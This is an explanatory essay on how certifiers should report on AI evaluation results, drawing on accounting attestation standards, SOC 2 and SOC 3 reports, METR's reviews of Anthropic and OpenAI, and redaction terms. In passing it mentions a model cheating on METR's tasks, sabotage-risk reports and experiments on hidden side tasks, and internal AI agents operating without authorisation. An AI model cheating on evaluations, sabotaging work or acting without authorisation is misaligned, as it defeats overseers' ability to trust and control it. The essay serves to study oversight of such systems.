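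A published standard for access can save readers from interpreting "appropriate access". The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes SecureBio, issued one called AEF-1 in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they should see its internal workings. They should also have enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented. SecureBio adds to the standard in its own practice by disclosing which versions of a model it could test and saying publicly if it thought its access was insufficient. A certifier could name the standard it used and list the conditions that the developer didn't meet.

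The assurance level belongs beside the procedures, since readers may otherwise mistake "nothing came to our attention" for the result of a full examination.

Readers need to know what the certifier is withholding and why. The Canadian institute recommends replacing a hazardous dataset with an account of how the testers created and validated it, and perhaps some artificial examples. Under STREAM, a developer with details too sensitive to publish should share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's attestation statement in its report.

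When a developer withheld a detail for security, the comparison study counted it as reported if the developer provided an attestation statement. This rewards developers for using a certifier, but a vague statement could earn as much credit as a precise one. The certifier should therefore say what it learned about each withheld detail, for example that two biologists marked 40 answers separately and agreed on 37.

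### Limits, conflicts and control over the text

An attestation describes a model at one time, and the model may change the following week. Accountants usually date their opinion and add a warning about later changes. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), which covers one of METR's own computer systems, the auditor's opinion applies as of 1 August 2025 and comes with a warning that controls may later become inadequate. But readers still have to guess when the opinion is too old to use. A certifier of AI results could give the statement an end date and list events that would make it expire sooner, such as further training or new tools.

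The limits should include statistical uncertainty, such as the range of 31% to 45% for the biology score. The Canadian institute wants almost every evaluation to report such a range.

An attestation statement should also list anything the certifier took on trust. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR wrote that it had to assume it was given good-faith answers about many claims, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

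A bare claim of independence is hard to test, so the certifier should state the facts behind it. SecureBio discloses in every public report whether a developer paid for the work, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules let donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that the standard can't address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The certifier could fix the employment problem by stating that nobody on the team has worked for the developer in the past two years or is discussing a job there, but no wording could remove the wish for future access, which affects almost every evaluator.

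Readers need to know who could change the text, because a developer with a veto can suppress a bad conclusion. The certifier should state what the developer was allowed to cut and whether the developer cut anything.

The signature identifies who is accountable for mistakes. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind, and a certifier could state in the attestation where readers can find any corrections.

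### Where the guidance disagrees

ISAE 3000 and AT-C 205, the accounting standards for attestation, cover most of the list. Both require an addressee, the subject, the criteria, the responsibilities of each party, significant inherent limitations, a conclusion, a signature and a date. They also require accountants to refer to their duty to be independent. Neither has a separate heading for expiry or for the client's approval rights, presumably because accountants assume that a client can't edit their opinion.

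The AI guidance is much more detailed about testing but less consistent about accountability. Neither STREAM's checklist nor OpenAI's list of details to include has an item on who paid for a test or who could edit the report. The Canadian institute includes conflicts of interest in its minimum, and *Audit Cards* (2025) puts the auditor's identity first among six kinds of context that evaluators should report. None of these lists has an entry for assurance level. That makes sense for evaluators who run their own tests, but a certifier checking someone else's result needs to state how thoroughly it checked.

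The sources also disagree about whether to cover the interpretation of results. The international network's best-practice document leaves it out, along with tests of safeguards and of AI agents. STREAM has a category for it, which includes predictions of the model's near-term performance and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Of the items in that category, an attestation has to include at least a conclusion.

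Another difference is that an accountant's report normally gives the firm's single conclusion, whereas STREAM calls for developers to describe notable disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) similarly calls for evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. A single conclusion is probably enough for a count of solved tasks, but the statement should disclose any disagreement among the certifier's biologists about whether the tasks measured the right skills.

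Sources disagree on how far to standardise reports. The Canadian institute expects templates to become more common, but warns that a rigid one could encourage gaming. Participants in a discussion summarised by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not settle how flexible reports should be. ISAE 3000 offers a compromise by specifying the elements of a report but not its format.

Developers already find STREAM demanding. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Between them, the three company reports met 8 of the 23 fully and another 8 partly. No report met the remaining 7, which include giving an example question and describing in full how the testers elicited the model's abilities. For one set of long biology questions, OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met only 8 of 22 criteria. The developers could have published many of the missing details,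 and only the rest would need a certifier.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

When the certifier can't give a clean conclusion, it has three alternatives under ISAE 3000. The choice depends on whether the claim is materially wrong or the certifier lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is confined to one part of the claim or "pervasive".

| | The problem is confined | The problem is pervasive |
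|---|---|---|
| The claim is materially wrong | *Qualified:* "Except for the comparison with human experts, which left out five of the twelve experts, the claim is fairly stated" | *Adverse:* "The claim is not fairly stated. The model solved 102 tasks, not 76" |
| The certifier lacks evidence | *Qualified:* "Except for the possible effect of earlier runs, whose logs we could not obtain, the claim is fairly stated" | *Disclaimer:* "We saw no transcripts and therefore express no conclusion" |

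An adverse conclusion says that the claim is wrong, whereas a disclaimer gives no conclusion either way. A developer may try to avoid an adverse conclusion by admitting the error in its own assertion, which would make the assertion true. AT-C 205 prevents this by requiring the accountant to give an opinion on the subject itself rather than on the assertion.

A certifier has to modify its conclusion if missing evidence could have revealed a material error and it can't get equivalent evidence another way. Suppose the developer withholds 20 of the 124 transcripts marked as failures, and the certifier agrees with all the other marks. Even if the model had solved all 20, its total would be 96 of 200, or 48%. The certifier can still give a clean conclusion that the score was below 50%, but not that it was exactly 38%. If the developer withholds 24, the total could be 100, and the certifier can't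 give a clean conclusion on either claim. The certifier could avoid this by reading the withheld transcripts at the developer's offices.

The reason transcripts are missing also affects what the certifier can conclude. Suppose a disk failure destroyed 40 of the 124 transcripts at random, and the certifier found no errors in the other 84. If the full set had contained 24 errors, the chance that all of them were in the missing transcripts would be less than one in a trillion. If the developer chose which 40 to withhold, this calculation doesn't apply, and the certifier has to allow for the worst case.

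A developer might also propose restrictions so severe that the certifier expects to disclaim a conclusion. ISAE 3000 then forbids the certifier to accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to. Without this rule, the developer could advertise that it had hired a certifier, knowing that the certifier could never reach a conclusion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's research risk argument

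METR's May 2026 review reached a conclusion that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

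METR found that the survey couldn't support such a strong conclusion. The most reassuring answer staff could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was 0.1%. Staff read at the start of the survey that it would be one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

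METR also objected to the argument itself because Anthropic had considered only full automation of research. If AI carried out all the experiments while humans set the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically and bring similar risks.

METR also learned in private correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted that person as thinking the model fell short of the threshold. METR's original review lists this as a significant issue, but the updated review omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

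Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any important field. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

An accountant would probably treat these as separate conclusions on two claims. METR's conclusion on "the risk is very low" was favourable, but its conclusion on "this report shows that the risk is very low" was adverse. Anthropic could quote the first accurately and still give readers the wrong impression of its own report. METR's summary table makes this easier because it marks the main claim "Agree" and never uses the harshest rating, "Critical issue(s)". METR reserves that rating for problems that would change its mind about the overall conclusion. METR's executive summary is harder to quote selectively because it puts both conclusions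 in one sentence.

An accountant might also have qualified the favourable conclusion by limiting it to AI research. Anthropic's claim covered research in every field and treated AI research as an early warning for the rest. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. METR disclosed this, so readers can limit the conclusion themselves.

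METR also disclosed the terms of the review. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It made no redactions. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

### A full statement and a vague one

The following specimen, with invented names, applies the whole list to the biology test.

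> To the public, and to regulators and buyers considering Harrow 2.
>
> Northfield AI claims that Harrow 2 (build 2.0.4) solved 76 of 200 biology tasks on 8–10 September 2026, below the 50% at which its policy treats a model as dangerous. Northfield set that threshold and the published rules, which allow ten attempts per task and require it to report its highest-scoring run.
>
> We examined this claim for reasonable assurance. We confirmed that Northfield tested the released model without its refusal training, marked all 200 transcripts again, and reran 30 randomly chosen failed tasks with our own prompts. The model solved none of them.
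>
> We saw every task, transcript and mark. Northfield refused us run logs from before 1 September, so we could not check for earlier, higher scores. The tasks and transcripts stay secret because they contain hazardous biology.
>
> On similar tasks, the model might score from 31% to 45%. Our work does not show that 50% is the right threshold or that the model is safe. This statement lapses on 1 April 2027, or earlier if Northfield retrains the model or gives it new tools.
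>
> Northfield paid us a fixed fee. Nobody on our team has worked for it in the past two years, owns its shares or is discussing a job there. It could remove hazardous text and trade secrets from this statement, but removed nothing, and could not block publication.
>
> Except for the possible effect of runs before 1 September, in our opinion the claim is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the published rules.
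>
> Ruth Haldane, for Calder Assurance, 20 October 2026

The conclusion is qualified because Northfield's rules require it to report its best run, and the missing logs might contain a better one. Calder could instead have written this:

> Calder Assurance has independently reviewed Northfield AI's biosecurity evaluation of Harrow 2. Our experts had extensive access and worked closely with Northfield throughout. They found the evaluation rigorous and identified no significant concerns. Some details remain confidential for security reasons.

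The whole statement could be true even if Calder had read only Northfield's summary of the results. The "confidential" details could include the score, and the model could have been an early build that refused half the questions. The phrase "extensive access" hides the fact that Calder was refused the logs, and the statement gives no criteria for "rigorous". Northfield might have written the text itself, or promised Calder a bonus for a favourable review. Because the statement has no date or build number, Northfield could still be quoting it a year later about a retrained Harrow 2.

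Suppose a former employee then published the log of a run from August that scored 54%. Readers of the full statement could see that the run fell within Calder's exception and that Northfield had refused to hand over that log. Someone with only the short version could not show that Calder had made a mistake, because that version omitted the model's score.

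## One report under nondisclosure, one for the public: SOC 2 and SOC 3

Some readers need more than a public statement. A regulator weighing Calder's opinion on Harrow 2 might want to know which failed tasks Calder reran, or which of Northfield's marks it hesitated over. Accountants meet a similar demand in computer security by writing two reports on one examination. The SOC 2 report is long and goes only to readers who qualify, while the SOC 3 report is short and open to anybody. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls.)

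### What the auditor examines

Suppose a hospital pays an outside company to store patient records and wants evidence that they are safe. The company can't let every customer inspect its servers, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Availability means that the system works when customers need it, and processing integrity means that the system handles data completely and accurately. According to *SOC 2 Academy*, a training series from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, every examination includes security, and the company decides which of the other four categories to add.

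Security alone has 33 criteria, on matters such as who can log in and how the company detects intrusions. The criteria set out what a company should achieve, and the company chooses the controls. For example, it may send a code to employees' phones at each login or give them a physical key. The AICPA lists "points of focus" for companies to consider under each criterion. A company's controls needn't address every point as long as the controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

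Before the auditor gives an opinion, the company writes a description of its system, including the services, staff, software and controls, and management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. ANS, a British cloud company, put its assertion at the front of a SOC 2 report on its managed services that covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 (ANS, 2025).

In a type 1 examination, the auditor considers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. ANS chose a full year, but QuesTek Innovations (2025), a materials design company, had a type 2 report that covered only the three months to 26 February 2024. A customer who hears only that a company "has a type 2" can't tell how long a period the report covers.

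A type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. To check a rule that staff lose access within a day of leaving, for example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left at random and look up when their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor records an exception. Two late closures in a sample of 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. These tests make up much of a typical report. In QuesTek's, the section on the security criteria takes up about 50 of just over 80 pages. QuesTek and ANS also added management's response to the exceptions their auditors found.

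The auditor can still give a clean opinion despite an exception if another control made up for the failure. For example, logging in may have required a company laptop, and both leavers may have returned theirs. If no other control made up for it, the auditor would have to consider a qualified or adverse opinion. The AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* includes a model for disclaiming an opinion when a scope limitation kept the auditor from getting the evidence.

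### Who may read a SOC 2 report

A US Department of Labor comparison table (2022) lists the readers of a SOC 2 report as the company's management, its customers, its business partners and "other specified parties". The AICPA's model restriction paragraph adds prospective customers, regulators and the accountants who advise these groups. All of them are supposed to understand the service, how it connects to their own systems, the criteria, and the limits of internal controls. OneTrust, a privacy software company, uses a shorter version in its report for the year to September 2025, restricting the report to management, customers and others with "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of its services.

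The restriction exists mainly because someone unfamiliar with the company might misread the report, for example by mistaking an exception for a breach or assuming a control covers a service it doesn't. To keep the report confidential, companies rely instead on nondisclosure agreements, which customers typically sign while deciding whether to buy. State of AI, an online guide, advises buyers of AI products to request the full type 2 report under such an agreement rather than rely on the summary in a vendor's portal.

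Companies don't always enforce these terms. OneTrust marks its report "Proprietary & Confidential" and prohibits unauthorised distribution, yet it has posted the report on its public website, where most of the people who can read it are not those the auditor wrote it for.

### What a SOC 3 reader misses

For a SOC 3 report, the auditor does the same kind of examination as for a type 2 SOC 2 report, against the same criteria, and can use the same work for both. The SOC 3 report leaves out the detail that a general reader might misunderstand, so it doesn't need to be restricted to certain readers.

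| | SOC 2 (type 2) | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Customers, regulators and others who understand the service | Anyone |
| Management's assertion | Included | Included |
| Description of the system | Detailed, with the controls | A short outline of what the examination covered |
| Auditor's opinion | Included | Included |
| Tests and results | Listed control by control | Left out |
| Exceptions | Listed, sometimes with management's response | Left out unless they changed the opinion |
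| Excluded subcontractors | Identified, with the controls they are expected to have | In general terms, if at all |
| Duties left to the customer | Listed | In general terms, if at all |

Two companies with clean SOC 3 reports can look identical even if one auditor found no exceptions and the other found a dozen that it judged tolerable. The hospital doesn't know about the accounts that stayed open, so it can't ask about them.

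The last two rows can matter even more. The AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* covers a company that "carves out" a subcontractor, meaning the auditor doesn't examine the subcontractor's controls. If the record company rents space in a data centre, the auditor may assume that the data centre locks its doors. The auditor may also assume that the hospital closes the accounts of its own former staff. If the hospital never learns that it is responsible for this, a former nurse could read patient records for months without making the auditor's opinion wrong.

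### Scope, price and automated compliance

The company decides which product the auditor examines, which categories to include and how long a period to cover. It also picks and pays the auditor. There is no public register of SOC 2 reports, so a company that receives an adverse opinion can keep it private. SOC 3 reports don't have to be published either, so a company can stop publishing them without telling outsiders why.

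Price competition makes the problem worse. Many buyers only check that a vendor has a SOC 2 report, so vendors who expect this have little reason to pay for a thorough one. Software platforms can save a good deal of tedious work by collecting evidence, such as system settings and access lists, and arranging it for the auditor. But the platform's seller profits from speed, and if it also recommends the auditor, the auditor may come to depend on it for clients. Early in 2026, accountants were warning that the push for high-volume SOC work threatened quality and objectivity, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*.

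In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells such a platform, of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company produced fake evidence, skipped major requirements, and wrote conclusions that audit firms then rubber-stamped. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, a vendor in the same business, the evidence for these claims included a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. The post also says that Delve's packages cost $6,000 to $15,000 and included a type 2 report and other certifications.

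Delve denied the allegations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, the MIT newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. But it also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits, and one founder admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve.

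The accusations remain anonymous and disputed. The template defence is partly plausible, because auditors everywhere use nearly the same wording for an opinion and small software companies often have the same few controls. But if DeepDelver is right that there was evidence of events that never happened, templates would not explain it. Delve's decision to drop some audit firms also suggests that it had come to doubt their work.

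Whoever was right, the episode exposes a weakness of restricted reports. A customer usually sees one vendor's report at a time and has agreed not to share it, so a hundred copied reports could each look convincing to a different reader. In this case, an outsider could compare the reports only after a leak.

The AICPA has since asked peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to make such comparisons. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's May 2026 alert but doesn't mention Delve. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests may show that the firm didn't follow professional standards. The firm may then have to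 change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early on.

Firms have a peer review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm that issues 200 reports a year could therefore issue 300 before its first review. If half of those were copies, a random sample of five would have about an 81% chance of including at least two, enough to notice the resemblance. If only a tenth were copies, the chance would be 8%. The new procedure should therefore catch a firm that copies routinely, but would probably miss one that copies only when it is busy.

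### Two reports on one biology test

Accountants have already begun to extend SOC 2 to AI. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of a SOC 2 examination and AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for one of its AI products and told CFO Dive that more than 900 technical tests of the product had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG's statement gives about as much detail as a SOC 3 report would. It doesn't include the number of minor vulnerabilities or the testers' criteria for separating minor from major ones.

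In the biology case, Calder could write a full report for regulators, security-cleared reviewers and major customers, and publish a shorter statement, like the specimen, for everyone else. The full report would give the mark for each numbered task, the settings and prompts, the 30 reruns, and Calder's correspondence with Northfield about the missing logs. METR has also sent companies private reports, but issuing two reports works as attestation only if the public one is tied to the private one.

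Calder should sign both reports on the same day, with the same claim, the same conclusion and every qualification repeated word for word. If it later corrects one, it should correct the other. In the public statement, it should identify the full report by its date and hash, and list the kinds of reader who have received it. A regulator could then confirm that it has the report the public statement is based on, and object if the statement sounds more reassuring than the full report.

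Calder could also improve on SOC 3 by publishing a count of its exceptions. "We disagreed with three marks, which would raise the score from 38% to 39.5%" reveals no biology, and it would let the public distinguish a flawless result from a tolerable one. Calder should also disclose any carve-outs, for example if an outside contractor wrote the answer key and Calder didn't check it, or if the safety case relies on customers leaving a filter switched on.

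The Delve case also suggests that some reader should receive all of a certifier's full reports. A regulator with 20 of them could see whether Calder had used the same sample sizes and paragraphs for every developer, whereas each developer's customers would see only one report.

### Controls and measurements

A SOC 2 auditor mostly checks whether a company did what it said it would, such as closing an account within a day, and two competent auditors with the same records should agree. Disagreement is much more likely over what a model can do, because the answer depends on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating. If Calder reran the biology test with better prompts and got 45%, it would have a second measurement rather than evidence that Northfield broke a rule, and Calder and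 Northfield might argue for weeks about which measurement was fairer.

The trust services criteria won't settle such arguments. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA proposed a revision in October 2026, with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, corrupted training data and automated decisions. If approved, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed an update to its criteria for the system description. The new topics concern how a company manages AI rather than how well a model can plan an attack.

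SOC 2 fits the developer's testing process much better than it fits the score. Northfield might have rules that staff register every run before they know the result, that a second person marks a sample of answers, and that nobody can delete a log. An auditor can test all three, and SOC 2's processing integrity category already suits a program that turns transcripts into a score. A type 2 report for the year would cover August, when somebody ran the test and got 54%, whereas a type 1 report would establish only that Northfield had a register on a certain day. Some auditors already combine SOC 2 with the controls of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in what State of AI calls a "SOC 2+" report, and they could add rules like Northfield's in the same way.

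Even here, the auditor would have to change its usual sampling. Suppose Northfield's computing bills show 60 test runs in a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random to look up in the register. If one run is missing from the register, the auditor has only a 42% chance of picking it. That would be acceptable when checking whether leavers' accounts were closed on time, because one late closure in 60 rarely matters. But a single unregistered run can overturn the claim about Harrow 2, so the auditor should check all 60.

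### When customers shouldn't see the full report

SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who understand the subject. With hazardous biology, the customers best able to interpret the transcripts, such as those with a good virology laboratory, are also the best able to misuse them. A nondisclosure agreement lets Northfield sue after a leak, which helps somewhat if the leaked material is a list of software controls but very little if it is a method for making a pathogen.

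Northfield would therefore need to divide the full report again.

| Document | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone | The claim, rules, conclusion, qualifications and number of exceptions |
| Full report | Regulators, and major customers under a nondisclosure agreement | Marks by task number, run logs, settings, reruns and disagreements, without the biology |
| Hazardous annex | Cleared reviewers, on secure premises | Tasks, answer key and transcripts |

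Customers would learn nearly everything about how Calder reached its conclusion, but they would still have to trust Calder on whether the tasks were any good. The cleared reviewers could check the tasks for them, provided somebody outside Northfield chose the reviewers and the reviewers could disagree publicly.

Customers may have little interest in the full report on an AI evaluation. A hospital reads a SOC 2 report because its patients' records are at stake. If Harrow 2 helped somebody make a weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from Northfield, so a customer has little reason to work through the run logs. Regulators do have a reason, and an insurer that had agreed to cover the losses might too. A developer that offered its full report only to customers would be giving it to the qualified readers least likely to find any mistakes in it.

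## Who decides what is redacted, and how the certifier reports it

Few people will see Calder's full report, so Northfield has the most to gain from controlling the public statement. Northfield has a fair claim to some control, since Calder has read its secrets and might publish one by accident. The terms of publication determine how much control it gets, and the two sides should agree on them before the work starts.

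| Terms | What Northfield can hide |
|---|---|
| Northfield approves the whole text | Any finding, including the conclusion |
| Northfield can cut any non-public fact | The evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion |
| Northfield can cut only agreed kinds of fact, such as hazardous biology | Facts it can pass off as one of those kinds |
| Calder publishes without consent | Only what it never showed Calder |

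A developer whose approval is required for the whole text rarely needs to block it, because it can ask for a softer adjective or delay approval until the model is on sale. A right to cut only facts doesn't let the developer change the conclusion, but it can remove the evidence for it. If Calder may write that the 38% result is unreliable but can't mention the August run that scored 54%, Northfield can dismiss the conclusion as an unsupported opinion.

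Evaluators can most easily publish without a developer's consent when they have no private evidence. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models and produced three of them without the company's involvement, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models. A certifier can't work without the developer's involvement, because only the developer can hand over the result it has to check. Few developers would hand over the records and also give up all say over the certifier's text, so it would probably take a law to secure both.

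### OpenAI's right to approve METR's text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but communications staff are responsible for the company's image, which makes them poorly suited to edit an independent evaluation.

In a footnote to the later report, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

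The informal understanding seems to have held, but this was an easy case. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, so OpenAI had little reason to block anything. If METR had concluded the opposite from private evidence, only that understanding would have kept OpenAI from blocking the report.

For GPT-5, METR's Sato listed the cuts in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. METR had removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions. Even a short list like this lets a sceptical reader see that the missing reasoning matters more than the missing context. A certifier should include the list in the statement itself, where readers will find it.

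### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and decides what to cut from the public versions. It showed METR the text of its pilot report on sabotage risk before and after the cuts, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed them by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. In March 2026 METR applied the same tests to five passages that Anthropic had cut from its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

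*Scope* means how much the developer cut and what sort of material it was. Anthropic marked each of the five cuts with a footnote where the text was missing. This is more useful than a general notice of redactions because readers can see which arguments have gaps. The footnotes are only reliable if somebody who has read the original confirms that the developer made no other cuts, as METR did for the 2025 report.

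*Justification* means whether the developer's public reason for a cut fits the material removed. Anthropic attributed four of the cuts to "intellectual property protection". METR accepted this, although it found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". These corrections are small, but the public sees only the stated reason for a cut. "Public safety" also sounds less self-interested than a reason that includes the company's own security.

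*Balance* refers to whether the developer's legitimate interest in secrecy outweighs society's interest in knowing. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. METR didn't identify the passage, so outsiders can't press Anthropic to release that information.

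For these reviews, METR defined *materiality* as whether a redaction bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. For the five passages, METR made the broader statement that the redacted information had not had a large influence on its conclusions.

The definition is too narrow, because a cut can also hide the reason a reviewer agrees. In the 2025 review, the only material cuts were of this kind. METR agreed that Anthropic's argument also covered Claude Opus 4.1, partly because of secret details about how that model differed from Opus 4 and a secret estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of how much computing a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but recommended that it summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.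 Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR relied on, but they can't judge whether that evidence justified its agreement.

The tests also apply only to passages that the developer wrote and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included information that the company disclosed only in private correspondence, such as the flaws in its experiment on hidden side tasks. METR mentioned those flaws in its own review, but they were not among the five redactions. A developer could therefore do well on all four tests by leaving awkward facts out of the first draft. A certifier can prevent this by treating anything relevant that it learned but could not publish as a redaction, even if the developer never wrote it into a report.

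### Four companies and one public report

METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company chose which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, and no company had the right to approve it or its conclusions. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies posed some risk of operating without authorisation, and that the risk was likely to grow.

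METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It described this as a notice, not a request for approval, and made only minor corrections and additions in response. Under these terms, a company can't demand a more favorable verdict in exchange for its approval, but it can still guess from its private report which facts will look bad and refuse to release them.

Because METR covered four companies in one report, a company that disliked the findings could not stop METR from publishing what it had learned about the other three. But companies could ask METR to anonymize facts about them, and a worrying fact about an unnamed company puts little pressure on any of the four. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities, though many readers would have wanted them.

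A company could also leave without its participation being disclosed, until it had approved the use of any non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth took part and left. The right to leave also gave each company leverage in any dispute over redactions. If METR had insisted on including an embarrassing fact, the company could have left and withdrawn all its other information too.

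METR disclosed that it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction, so it accepted some that it might have contested. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR neither marked these cuts nor mentioned them in its redaction summary. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions.

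Leaving out a claim that an evaluator can't defend is ordinary good practice. It introduces bias only if the evaluator is stricter with claims that are unflattering to the company than with flattering ones. METR did not say whether it had also dropped weak claims in the companies' favour. A certifier could record every claim it drops, the reason, and whether the claim favoured the company, then publish the totals. If it had dropped nine unflattering claims and one flattering one, readers would have reason to suspect bias.

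### METR's October 2026 policy

METR concluded from the pilot that future assessments need clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn. In October 2026 it published "Our approach to working with AI companies", a policy for projects that the public might rely on to understand risks.

METR first described how the policy works in practice in two reports on Anthropic in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

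METR has given up very little here that a developer would readily have granted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information, and an evaluator that insisted on publishing such information would probably get less access. What METR kept is more valuable to readers, because a developer can no longer remove the main evidence for a finding without readers knowing that some is missing.

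However, the policy lets a company redact "any non-public information", which is nearly everything an evaluator learns there. The company doesn't have to show that a fact is hazardous or valuable to competitors. The policy therefore does much more to expose redactions than to limit them. METR wrote in its November review of the risk report that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. In a second report, published the same day under the same terms, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A reader who knows only that an evaluator worked under the policy can't tell which kind of report to expect.

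The policy also gives METR a right to disclose, which METR can choose not to use. METR did use it at the top of both November reports. A certifier could make disclosure a duty by including a redaction summary in every statement, even when the developer cut nothing. If a summary appeared only when something had been cut, readers who found none might assume nothing was cut, even if the certifier had just failed to include one.

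### "Important to our conclusions"

The Frontier Risk Report summarizes its redactions in one sentence. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted information that was "important to our conclusions". Readers learn that someone who saw all the evidence thinks the missing part would not have changed the main findings, but not how many cuts there were, what they concerned or whether the missing facts were mostly reassuring.

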